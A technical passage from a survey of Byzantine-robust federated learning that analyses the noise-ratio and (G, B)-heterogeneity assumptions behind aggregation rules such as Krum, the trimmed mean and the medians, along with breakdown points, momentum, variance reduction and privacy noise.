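The slip in the printed proof is in the first inequality, which replaces $g$ with the average of the selected vector's honest neighbours, as if that average had mean $g$. It may not, because Krum picks those neighbours for their closeness to the vector. The later steps do account for selection by adding up the errors of all the clients that Krum might have picked, which partly explains the size of η.

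The gap therefore looks repairable. The root-mean-square distance between the neighbours' average and $g$ is at most $\sqrt{(n-f)/(n-2f-2)}$ times the total noise, so by the triangle inequality, adding this factor to η closes the gap. At $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, this raises η from 9.55 to 10.8 and lowers the permitted ratio from 10.5% to 9.2%.

Karimireddy and colleagues instead prove a new bound for Krum combined with bucketing, in which the server first averages the updates in small random groups. Their bound avoids the large factor but requires that fewer than a quarter of the vectors reaching Krum be malicious. Other analyses avoid the issue of selection by bounding the error in terms of the honest updates that actually arrived, as (f, κ)-robustness does. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives such a bound for a version of MultiKrum. If four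 of 20 clients are malicious and the rule averages 16 of the 20 updates, the distance between its result and the average of the honest updates is at most 0.54 times the largest distance between two honest updates.

### Why the ratio condition fails near a minimum

The true gradient is zero at a minimum, so any noise there exceeds a tenth of the gradient's length. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and each example $z$ contributes the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$. An example's gradient is $w - z$, so the noise comes from the scatter of the examples and does not depend on $w$. If the examples have a standard deviation of 1 and clients use batches of 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With twenty clients, four of them malicious, the 2017 condition holds only while $w$ is more than 0.955 from the minimum. For the condition to hold ten times closer to the minimum, the clients need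 batches of 10,000.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero, but their convergence theorem assumes the ratio condition at every model, which implies that there is no noise wherever the gradient is zero. They acknowledge this problem and therefore interpret the theorem to mean that training reaches a basin in which the gradient has norm at most $\eta(n,f)\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Inside the basin, malicious clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

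Models flexible enough to fit every example perfectly are an exception. Suppose each example's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a(w-w^*)^2$, with the same minimum $w^*$ but a different steepness $a$. The noise then shrinks in proportion to the gradient. At any distance from the minimum, the ratio of noise to gradient is the standard deviation of $a$ divided by its mean and by the square root of the batch size. If the standard deviation of $a$ equals its mean, batches of 92 examples satisfy the 2017 condition throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such flexibility common in deep learning, though they use it to deal with heterogeneity.

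Later convergence theorems drop the comparison with the gradient. They assume only that the noise variance has some finite bound at every model, and this bound appears in the final error. For example, Ruan and colleagues prove an error floor proportional to $\kappa\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance. A system that violates the 2017 condition can therefore still have a valid guarantee, though possibly a weak one.

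### Moment conditions for the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues analyse a setting in which each client draws $N$ examples once from a distribution common to all clients, then computes the full gradient on them in every round. There is no batch noise, but the clients still differ because they hold different examples. By the definitions above, this is a mild form of heterogeneity. Like noise, it shrinks as $N$ grows, but training for more rounds cannot average it away.

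For the coordinate-wise median, they impose two conditions on the gradient of a single example's loss. Its variance, summed over all parameters, must be at most a constant $V^2$. In addition, each coordinate $X$ of this gradient must have bounded absolute skewness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|X-\mathbb{E}X|^3}{\mathrm{Var}(X)^{3/2}} \le S .$$

The second condition is needed because the median of a lopsided distribution is not its mean. If 90% of examples have the derivative 0 and 10% have the derivative 10, the mean is 1 and the median is 0. If every client held one example, the median over many clients would be 0 and the model would not change, even with no malicious clients. If every client averages 100 examples, the clients' gradients scatter almost symmetrically around 1, so their median is close to 1. The skewness bound controls how quickly the median approaches the mean as each client averages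 more examples.

For the trimmed mean, they use a stronger condition and assume that each coordinate is sub-exponential, which means that for some constant $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)} \le e^{v^2\lambda^2/2} \quad\text{whenever } |\lambda| < 1/v .$$

This condition requires extreme values to become exponentially rare. A distribution in which the chance of exceeding $t$ falls like $1/t^4$ meets the median's conditions but not this one.

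In return, the trimmed mean has the better error rate. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the number of parameters, the error of the learned model is of the order

$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

for the trimmed mean, while the median has an additional term $1/N$. For strongly convex losses, no algorithm can improve on the trimmed mean's rate. With twenty clients, four malicious ones and 100 examples per client, the two common terms are 0.020 and 0.022 and the median's extra term is 0.010. With 10,000 examples per client, the extra term is 0.0001, about a twentieth of either of the others.

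The conditions must hold for all models in a bounded parameter space. The server can keep the model in this space by projecting it back after every step. None of the conditions compares the noise with the gradient, so they can also hold at a minimum.

### Measuring the ratio during training

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, tested the ratio condition by training an image classifier and estimating the ratio for honest gradients at several batch sizes up to 256, averaged over the first 100 steps. They compared the results with the limits for two rules, MultiKrum and minimum-diameter averaging. The second rule finds the $n-f$ updates whose largest pairwise distance is smallest and returns their average. The proof for minimum-diameter averaging requires the ratio to be below $(n-f)/(2f)$, a much looser limit than Krum's.

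For eighteen clients, the formulas and the paper's verdicts are as follows:

| Rule | Malicious f | Ratio must be below | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 1 | 0.16 | Not met, even with batches of 256 |
| MultiKrum | 5 | 0.08 | Not met, even with batches of 256 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1 | 8.5 | Met with batches of 32 and 128 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 5 | 1.3 | Not met, even with batches of 256 |

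The last row implies that the ratio was above about 1.3 with batches of 256, so the noise in a client's update was larger than the gradient it was meant to estimate. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so meeting MultiKrum's limit of 0.08 would take batches of more than 60,000 examples. The paper's two datasets contain 60,000 and 70,000 images in total. Krum's newer coefficient gives a looser limit, 0.33 for these numbers, which would still require batches of nearly 4,000 examples.

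These measurements come from the start of training, when the gradient is usually large, so the ratio would normally get worse later. But they cover what El Mhamdi and colleagues call an academic model and dataset, and a different model could have quite different noise.

An attack can fail even when the ratio condition is violated. Guerraoui and colleagues stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that they knew of no necessary condition in the literature. But El Mhamdi and colleagues also ran "a little is enough", an attack that exploits noise. The malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients in each coordinate, then send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation. The noisier the honest updates, the further the attackers can shift theirs without standing out.

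With minimum-diameter averaging and eight malicious clients out of twenty, the model's accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. The loss of accuracy became clear once more than a fifth of the clients were malicious, and larger batches reduced it. The theory would predict these results, but the experiment does not rule out causes other than the violated condition.

### What lowers the noise

The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to use a larger batch. Averaging $b$ independent examples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{b}$, so halving the noise takes four times the computation. A client can also send the gradient over all its data, which has no sampling noise. For a hospital with 50,000 images, this takes about 390 times as much computation per round as a batch of 128.

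Momentum achieves a similar reduction by averaging over time. In each round the client computes a new batch gradient $g_t$ but sends

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t ,$$

where β is between 0 and 1. As Karimireddy and colleagues explain, this averages over roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients. If the model barely moves and $\beta = 0.9$, the noise variance settles at $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, or one nineteenth, of its original value. A ratio of 1.3 would fall to about 0.3, which is still far above MultiKrum's limit of 0.08.

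Momentum is especially useful against attackers who push slightly in the same direction every round. Averaging over rounds largely cancels honest noise, because its direction keeps changing, but it doesn't cancel the attackers' push. A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to notice in a single round. Averaging with $\beta = 0.9$ reduces the honest standard deviation to 0.23 of its original value, which makes the same shift more than twice the new standard deviation.

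The drawback of momentum is that old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model, so the more a client relies on them, the less the model may move between rounds. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues therefore sets β to one minus $8L$ times the step size, where $L$ is the smoothness constant. The largest permitted step, $1/(8L)$, leaves no momentum, and a step a hundred times smaller gives $\beta = 0.99$. With suitable settings, the error from the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Phones that the server invites only occasionally can't easily benefit, because their last gradient may be hundreds of rounds old.

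Variance reduction uses an occasional full gradient to correct batch gradients, and *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) proposes it as a remedy for Byzantine clients. In the standard form, a client computes its full gradient at a reference model $\tilde{w}$ and stores it. In later rounds it draws a batch and computes the batch gradient at both the current model and $\tilde{w}$. It subtracts the second from the first, adds the stored full gradient, and sends the result. An unusual batch affects both batch gradients in much the same way, so most of its effect cancels.

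In the example with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$, the noise cancels completely, so the client sends its exact gradient whatever batch it draws. In general, if the individual losses are smooth, the remaining noise is at most proportional to the distance between the current model and $\tilde{w}$. This helps most late in training, when the model moves little and the ratio condition is hardest to meet. Clients must still recompute the full gradient periodically.

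The server can also reduce noise by itself, using the bucketing step of Karimireddy and colleagues, which averages random pairs of updates. This halves the noise variance, but one malicious update contaminates its pair. If four of twenty clients are malicious, up to four of the ten pairs can be contaminated. Krum's original theorem then no longer applies, because with four contaminated vectors it requires at least eleven in total.

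### Privacy noise and heavy tails

Some systems add noise on purpose. An update can reveal information about the examples behind it, so a client that does not trust the server may add random noise before sending it. The usual standard is differential privacy. It limits how much the presence of one example can change the probability of any output, to a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small allowance δ. If no single example's gradient is longer than $C$, Guerraoui and colleagues give the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that the client must add to each parameter as

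$$s = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon} .$$

The client adds this noise to all $d$ parameters, so its total length is $\sqrt{d}\,s$, while the true gradient is never longer than $C$. For a model with a million parameters, batches of 256, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the noise is at least 83 times as long as the gradient. Krum's 2017 limit on this ratio is 0.105 for twenty clients, four of them malicious. Meeting it would take batches of more than 200,000 examples, even if nothing else contributed noise. With batches of 256, minimum-diameter averaging could tolerate fewer than one malicious client in 166.

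Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that either the batch size must grow with $\sqrt{d}$ or the tolerated fraction of malicious clients must shrink accordingly. For strongly convex losses, they show that the final error of any rule satisfying the angle and moment conditions can grow in proportion to $d$ when clients add privacy noise, but does not depend on $d$ when they don't. A trusted server could avoid the problem by collecting noise-free updates and adding noise only after aggregation, but Guerraoui and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that every client trusts the server with its data.

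Gradients can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few examples have extremely large ones. Krum's convergence theorem requires bounds on moments up to the fourth, and the median's guarantee requires a bound on the third. If the chance of a gradient exceeding $t$ falls only like $1/t^{1.5}$, the variance is infinite, and averaging a thousand examples narrows the typical spread about tenfold, compared with about thirty-twofold when the variance is finite. A client that samples from a fixed dataset always has finite moments, so in practice heavy tails make the constants in the bounds very large. Those constants may depend on a few examples that a short trial never draws.

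Some rules also have to be tuned to the size of the noise to work properly. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues recommend for practical use, starts from a guess of the average and limits how far any one update can pull the result away from it. The right limit depends on the variance of the honest updates. They use a simple formula for the limit in their experiments and leave open how to make the rule adapt automatically.

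### What a designer can enforce

The premise covers only honest clients, which run the training code as supplied. A designer can therefore set the batch size, momentum or variance reduction in that code, and malicious clients who ignore the settings do not violate the premise. The evidence for an assurance argument would be a review of the code and a check that clients have enough data and computing power to run it. If the code computes full gradients, the sampling noise is zero.

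The server can also easily enforce a finite bound on the variance without trusting the clients' code. If it shortens every update longer than $C$ to length $C$, the variance of the honest updates cannot exceed $C^2$. But this bound is usually too loose to be useful. With the trimmed mean's coefficient of 2.67, the guarantee would permit a squared error of $2.67\,C^2$ in one round, while the average of the shortened honest updates has a squared length of at most $C^2$. The guarantee would therefore allow an aggregate that points in the opposite direction from that average. Shortening also biases the honest updates, so they no longer average to the true gradient.

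The ratio condition is harder to check, because no setting in the code determines the length of the true gradient. A designer can measure the ratio in a trial among trusted clients and claim the 2017 guarantee only for the part of training where the ratio stayed below the limit. This assumes the live run passes through models with similar noise and gradients. Checking the ratio during the live run is harder, since the server would have to estimate it from updates that may include malicious ones.

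Using full gradients removes the need to measure sampling noise, but it does not satisfy the assumption in Krum's 2017 theorem that every honest update is a fresh draw around the same true gradient. Two hospitals with different patients will send different updates in every round, even if both compute full gradients.

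## The premise that client data are similar

Reducing sampling noise does not bring the true gradients of clients with different data closer together, so robustness theorems need a separate assumption that limits how far apart they are. These assumptions range from requiring identical true gradients to allowing differences that grow with the gradient's size.

### From identical data to the (G, B) bound

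Krum's 2017 theorem assumes the strongest version of this premise, that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. This is false when the clients are phones whose owners write in different languages.

The uniform bound allows differences but caps them. For some constant $G$ and every model $w$, the honest clients $\mathcal{H}$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 .$$

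The weakest of the standard versions, (G, B)-dissimilarity, replaces the right-hand side with

$$G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w)\rVert^2 ,$$

so honest clients may disagree more where the honest loss is steep. Setting $B = 0$ gives back the uniform bound, and setting both constants to zero makes all the honest gradients equal.

Ruan and colleagues say that $G$ reflects how far apart the clients' best models are, and $B$ reflects differences in the scale of their gradients. Two examples show the difference. If two clients have the losses $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ in a single parameter θ, their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $\theta-3$. Each gradient is 1 away from the average at every θ, so $G = 1$ and $B = 0$. If the losses are $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac32\theta^2$, both clients' best model is θ = 0, but their gradients are θ and 3θ. The variance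 is $\theta^2$ and the squared average gradient is $4\theta^2$, so $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1/4$.

At a minimum of the honest loss, the honest gradient is zero, so the $B$ term vanishes and $G^2$ alone must bound the disagreement between the honest clients' gradients. $G^2$ can be zero only if every honest client's gradient is also zero there, as happens with a model flexible enough to fit all the clients' data at once.

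### A regression with no finite G

The uniform bound fails for one of the simplest learning tasks. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a one-parameter linear regression on two clients, both honest. The model predicts $\theta x$ for an example with feature $x$ and target $y$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The first client holds one example with $x=1$ and $y=0$, so its gradient is $\theta$. The second holds one example with $x=0$ and $y=1$. The model predicts 0 for this example whatever the value of $\theta$, so the second client's gradient is always 0.

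The variance of these two gradients is $\theta^2/4$. It is 1 at θ = 2 and 10,000 at θ = 200, so no finite $G$ bounds it for all models. The looser bound holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=1$, because the average gradient is θ/2 and its square is also $\theta^2/4$.

The uniform bound fails when clients' losses differ in curvature. In least-squares regression with one feature, a client's gradient has the form $a_i\theta - b_i$, where $a_i$ is the average of its squared feature values. Unless all honest clients have the same $a_i$, the differences between their gradients grow without limit as θ grows. A dose could have the same effect on patients at two hospitals, and the hospitals' gradients could still violate the bound because one hospital gives a wider range of doses.

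A server can restore a finite $G$ by confining the parameters to a bounded region, but $G$ then depends on the worst point in that region. If θ must stay between −10 and 10, the example has $G^2 = 25$, which is also the largest squared honest gradient in the region. If κ is at least 1, a guarantee that the squared gradient ends up at most $25\kappa$ is uninformative, because every allowed θ already satisfies it.

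In practice, robust training can succeed on such tasks. Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones. Training converged under the four attacks they tried. Theorems based on the uniform bound could not explain this convergence.

### Two scenarios the server cannot tell apart

The looser premise comes at a price, because it lowers the fraction of malicious clients that any algorithm can tolerate. Allouah and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations in which the server receives the same messages but should return different models. With twenty clients, four of them malicious, their construction can look like this:

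| Clients | Loss | Preferred θ | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $2(\theta-z)^2$ | $z$ | honest | malicious |
| 5 to 16 | $\theta^2/(2K)$ | 0 | honest | honest |
| 17 to 20 | $2\theta^2$ | 0 | malicious | honest |

Because $K is large, the losses of the twelve clients in the middle are almost flat. In each scenario, the four malicious clients follow the training procedure on invented data. The best model for the honest clients is close to $z$ in scenario 1 and exactly 0 in scenario 2. Any model the server returns is at least about $z/2$ away from one of these two models, which adds at least about $z^2/8$ to the honest clients' loss in that scenario.

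The damage therefore depends on how large $z$ can be without violating the premise. With $G=1$ and $B^2=3$, the proof allows $z^2 = K/24$. This gives $z = 10$ and an excess loss of about 12.5 for $K = 2{,}400$, and $z = 100$ and an excess loss of about 1,250 for $K = 240{,}000$. Since $K$ can be as large as we like, no finite error bound is possible.

The premise does not prevent this because the honest clients hardly disagree where $G$ matters. At the best model of scenario 1 with $K=2{,}400$, every honest gradient is shorter than 0.02. Far from that model, the first four clients have steep gradients and the other twelve have gradients near zero, but the variance is only about three times the squared honest gradient, which $B^2=3$ allows.

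The general theorem covers honest losses that are smooth and strongly convex, with $G>0$. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all such losses unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. Since the messages are identical in the two scenarios, the server gains nothing by remembering earlier rounds, using momentum or even collecting every client's complete loss function. Ruan and colleagues state the result for deterministic algorithms, but randomness helps little. Any model the server draws has an excess loss of at least about $z^2/8$ when averaged over the two scenarios, so the expected excess loss is at least that large in one of them.

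| B² | Breakdown point | Most malicious clients among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 |

Earlier papers had assumed such limits without proving them necessary. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, required the malicious fraction to be at most on the order of $1/B^2$. The lower breakdown point may also explain why, in an image-classification experiment by Allouah and colleagues, several robust rules failed well before half of the clients were malicious.

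### What the breakdown point counts

The formula has a simple meaning for clients like the two in the regression example. Suppose that $k$ of $h$ honest clients have the gradient θ and the others have the gradient 0, because their data carry no information about the parameter. The average gradient is $k\theta/h$, and dividing the variance by its square gives

$$B^2 = \frac{h}{k} - 1 .$$

With sixteen honest clients, $B^2$ is 0 if all of them are informative, 1 if eight are, 3 if four are and 15 if only one is. Substituting $B^2$ and $n = h+f$ into the breakdown condition reduces it to $f<k$, so malicious clients must be fewer than the honest clients whose data bear on the parameter, not just fewer than all honest clients.

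Four attackers can defeat sixteen honest clients when the honest clients hold different data. Suppose the honest clients are hospitals and only four of them treat a rare disease. Four malicious clients can claim to treat it too and report invented results. The other twelve hospitals have no data on the disease, so they cannot help the server decide which group to believe. If only one hospital treats the disease, a single malicious client is enough.

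The theorem concerns the worst case for a given $B$. Some problems with a large $B$ may be easier, for instance if the server has information that only certain hospitals treat the disease. That information would have to come from a source other than the updates.

### The unavoidable error below the breakdown point

When the malicious fraction is below the breakdown point, the premise puts an upper limit on $K$ and hence on the distance between the two scenarios. The remaining distance still causes an error. Allouah and colleagues show that the excess honest loss that an algorithm can guarantee is never smaller than

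$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 ,$$

where μ is the strong-convexity constant. For the squared gradient, the corresponding limit replaces $1/(8\mu)$ with $1/4$. With $n=20$ and $f=4$, it is $0.083\,G^2$ when $B=0$, $0.125\,G^2$ when $B^2=1$, $0.25\,G^2$ when $B^2=2$, and $2.5\,G^2$ when $B^2=2.9$. It grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 3.

A system can therefore be below its breakdown point and still have no useful guarantee. A small mistake in $B$ also matters much more near the threshold. Raising $B^2$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the limit by less than 4%, but raising it from 2.8 to 2.9 doubles it.

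### The condition κB² < 1

The convergence theorem for this premise follows from the same one-step argument as before. A rule with robustness coefficient κ, applied to gradients that satisfy the (G, B) bound, has an aggregation error $e_t$ with

$$\lVert e_t\rVert^2 \le \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w_t)\rVert^2 .$$

The honest loss is certain to fall only if the gradient is longer than the error. If $\kappa B^2$ is 1 or more, the permitted error is always at least as long as the gradient, even very far from a solution. The aggregate could be zero at any model, and the proof guarantees no progress. If $\kappa B^2<1$, Allouah and colleagues obtain, for step size $1/L$,

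$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\,(\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T} .$$

The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ appears twice, so a value near zero both raises the error floor and lengthens training. If $\kappa B^2=0.8$, the floor is five times as high as with $B=0$, and the second term takes five times as many rounds to reach a given size. Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training in their experiments, but they leave open whether every robust algorithm must slow down.

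If a rule's coefficient were at the theoretical minimum, $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$, the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ would be equivalent to $f/n<1/(2+B^2)$, and the theorem would cover every case in which a guarantee is possible. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves this minimum, and the common rules have much larger coefficients. The table uses the proven coefficients for $n=20$ and $f=4$.

| Rule | κ | Theorem covers B² below |
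|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable rule | 0.33 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 0.375 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 7.11 | 0.14 |
| Krum | 8 | 0.125 |

Having fewer malicious clients helps the trimmed mean far more than the other rules. For $B^2=1$, the theorem covers the trimmed mean with up to two malicious clients out of twenty, while the breakdown point allows six. Krum's proven coefficient is always above 6 and the medians' is always above 4, so the theorem never covers Krum when $B^2 \ge 1/6$ or the medians when $B^2 \ge 1/4$. Even with nearest-neighbour mixing, the theorem supports a breakdown point below the optimum.

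The gap is partly due to the rules themselves. In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent 1, seven honest clients sent 0 and four malicious clients sent 0, and Krum and both medians returned 0. If the nine clients have the gradient θ instead of 1, these rules return 0 at every model, so the model stays where it started, however far that is from the minimum. Yet $G=0$ and $B^2$ is only 0.78, well below 3. Under a uniform bound, the model could stall like this only where the honest gradient is small.

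The trimmed mean has no such problem on the same data, although its $\kappa B^2$ is 2.07 and the theorem doesn't apply. After it deletes the four largest and four smallest values, the mean of the rest lies between $5\theta/12$ and $3\theta/4$ whatever the attackers send. With step size $1/L$, each round therefore leaves at most a third of the distance to the minimum. The same reasoning shows that the trimmed mean converges as long as at least five of the sixteen honest clients are informative, and no algorithm could do better here. These problems have one parameter and a minimum that all honest clients share, so they show only that $\kappa B^2<1$ isn't necessary for a particular rule to converge on a particular problem.

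Ruan and colleagues prove a different kind of lower bound, which applies when all we know about the rule is its coefficient κ. In that case, the floor $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ is unavoidable, up to constant factors. A better guarantee requires a smaller coefficient or an argument about the specific rule, like the one for the trimmed mean above.

They also extend the upper bound to gradients computed on random batches, where the condition becomes slightly stricter. With steps of at most $\delta/L$, for some δ below 1/4, they require

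$$\kappa B^2 < \frac{1-4\delta}{1+2\delta} .$$

Steps a tenth of the usual size thus require $\kappa B^2<0.5$, and steps a hundredth of that size require $\kappa B^2<0.94$. Without momentum, sampling noise adds a floor proportional to $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, so heterogeneity also increases the effect of noise.

### Convex losses

For convex problems, Allouah and colleagues give a way to calculate the constants instead of assuming them. Let each honest client's loss be convex, and let $L_{\max}$ be the largest of their smoothness constants. The honest loss must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that its squared gradient is at least $2\mu$ times its excess over the minimum. (Every strongly convex loss satisfies it.) The (G, B) bound then holds with

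$$G^2 = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w^*)\rVert^2 , \qquad B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1 ,$$

where $w^*$ minimises the honest loss. This makes $G$ easy to interpret, because it depends only on how much the clients disagree at the best model.

However, the formula for $B$ limits which aggregation rules the convergence theorem covers. $L_{\max}$ can't be smaller than μ, so the calculated $B^2$ is never below 1, and the theorem therefore needs κ below 1. This requirement excludes plain Krum and both medians at their proven coefficients, whatever the number of malicious clients. The trimmed mean with two malicious clients out of twenty has a coefficient of 0.84, so the theorem covers it only if $L_{\max}$ is less than 1.1 times μ. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times μ, then $B^2$ is 19, and the theorem covers the trimmed mean only when fewer than about one client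 in 117 is malicious.

The proven coefficients are only upper bounds, but tighter bounds could not help Krum or the medians at $n=20$ and $f=4$, because the smallest valid coefficient of each is at least 1.29.

The formula can overestimate $B$, so a better value could rescue them. Suppose all honest clients hold identical data, and their common loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another. Their gradients are equal, so the true $B$ is zero, but the formula gives $B^2=199$. This large value comes from the problem's bad scaling, not from disagreement between clients. In the two-client regression, where the true value is 1, the formula gives 3.

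The minimum of 1 comes from a step in the proof that bounds $(a+b)^2$ by $2a^2+2b^2$. The inequality $(a+b)^2\le(1+t)a^2+(1+1/t)b^2$ holds for every positive $t$, and using it instead gives

$$B^2=(1+t)\frac{L_{\max}}{\mu}-1 , \qquad G^2=\Big(1+\frac1t\Big)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w^*)\rVert^2 .$$

If $L_{\max}=\mu$ and $t=0.1$, then $B^2=0.1$, and even Krum with $\kappa=8$ meets the condition. However, $G^2$ rises from twice the mean squared gradient at $w^*$ to eleven times. The change helps less on realistic problems, since $L_{\max}/\mu$ is often far above 1 and Krum in this example would need it to be below 1.125.

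Allouah and colleagues also compared their bound for convex losses with the measured errors in a regression with twenty honest clients. The two curves had similar shapes and were close when few clients were malicious. Once more than a quarter were malicious, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training and was too loose to be informative. They consider this an artefact of the constants in the proof. The plotted bound is also not guaranteed to hold, because they took κ from the largest error ratio observed under four attacks, and an untested attack might produce a larger one.

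### Regression with fresh data

In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) try to derive $G$ and $B$ from a statistical model of the data. In the linear version, each honest client $i$ has its own true parameters $\theta_i^\star$, and its targets are $\theta_i^\star X$ plus noise. In every round, the client draws τ new examples and sends the gradient of its squared error on them. $G^2$ consists of one term for differences between the clients' true parameters and a label-noise term that shrinks as τ grows. $B^2$ is proportional to $1/\tau$, up to logarithmic factors.

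This appears to remove the obstacle. For any robust rule with a fixed κ, clients can use batches large enough to make $\kappa B^2$ small, which leaves $f<n/2$ as the only limit on the number of malicious clients. Toso and colleagues therefore describe their result as replacing the condition on κ with a minimum sample size.

The result depends heavily on another assumption, that every honest client's features have the identity matrix as their second-moment matrix. This means that each feature's square averages 1 and the product of any two different features averages 0. All clients' expected losses then have the same curvature in every direction, so their true gradients differ by constants that do not depend on the model. The uniform bound therefore holds, and the true $B$ is zero. The $B$ that shrinks with τ measures only how far a finite batch departs from the assumed matrix.

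The two-client regression violates this assumption, since the average squared feature is 1 for one client and 0 for the other. More data would not help, because both clients' gradients are already exact. The result therefore does not contradict the breakdown point of $1/(2+B^2)$, whose proof relies on clients with very different curvatures.

Toso and colleagues point out that a client can satisfy the assumption by whitening (rescaling and rotating) its features, if it knows their second-moment matrix and that matrix is invertible. The client whose feature is always 0 can't do this. Whitening each client separately also changes the meaning of the shared parameters. If two clients have the same true slope of 2 but typical feature sizes of 1 and 3, their slopes after whitening are 2 and 6. The clients now have equal curvature but different best parameters, so the heterogeneity appears in $G$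 instead of $B$.

The required batches could also be very large. Apart from unspecified constants, the minimum batch size is

$$(R^2+1)^2\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \kappa+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\Big\}\cdot\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|\,T\,(d+q)}{\delta} ,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector, $d$ the number of features, $q$ the number of outputs and δ the permitted probability of failure. Under the assumption on the features, $R^2$ is at least $d$. With 100 features, one output, sixteen honest clients, 1,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the expression is at least 200,000 for a rule with a small κ and 1.6 million for Krum with $\kappa=8$. Each client needs that many new examples in every round. The constants could make the real requirement smaller or larger, so these figures mainly show how quickly it grows with the number of features.

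For nonlinear models, several other assumptions replace the one about second moments. All honest clients must draw their inputs from the same distribution, so they may differ only in how inputs relate to targets. Hospitals with different patient populations violate this, as do clients that each hold images of a single digit. The model's output must also change at a bounded rate as its parameters change, the prediction errors must have light tails, and the honest loss must be smooth and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Toso and colleagues justify the last condition by citing heavily overparameterised networks. Such networks usually have more parameters than training examples, but the minimum batch size that Toso and colleagues require grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

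Even when all the assumptions hold, an error remains that is proportional to κ times the differences between the clients' true models. Toso and colleagues leave local training steps, partial participation, and the reuse of a fixed local dataset to future work. Their theorem therefore does not cover a hospital that trains on the same records in every round.

### Other ways to weaken the premise

The convergence proof uses the heterogeneity bound only at the models that training visits. If each honest client's loss is smooth and the model cannot move far from its starting point, it is therefore enough to bound heterogeneity at the starting model. If the honest gradients have variance $V_0$ there, their standard deviation at distance $r$ from the start is at most $\sqrt{V_0}+L_{\max}\,r$. The server can limit this distance by shortening the aggregate after applying the robust rule, which has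 the same effect as taking a smaller step. Shortening individual updates before applying the rule is riskier. Toso and colleagues cite a finding that doing so with a fixed threshold does not always preserve (f, κ)-robustness, which led to methods with adaptive thresholds.

The drawback is that the constant $G$ grows with the distance travelled. With $V_0=1$, $L_{\max}=1$ and a permitted distance of 10, $G$ is 11, and the error floor is 121 times as high as with $G=1$. This approach also doesn't avoid the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ in examples like the two-client regression, where the variance at the starting model is exactly $B^2$ times the squared honest gradient. A uniform bound that covers this model gives a floor of at least $\kappa B^2$ times the initial squared gradient, so if $\kappa B^2$ is 1 or more, the guarantee holds even if training makes no progress.

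Methods can also target one source of heterogeneity, such as differences in label proportions between clients. Suppose that 10% of the scans at one clinic and 50% at another show a disease. If the first clinic multiplies the loss on positive scans by 3 and on negative scans by 0.78, and the second uses 0.6 and 1.4, both train as if 30% of their scans were positive. If positive scans look alike at both clinics, and negative scans do too, the clinics then have the same expected loss and therefore the same true gradient.

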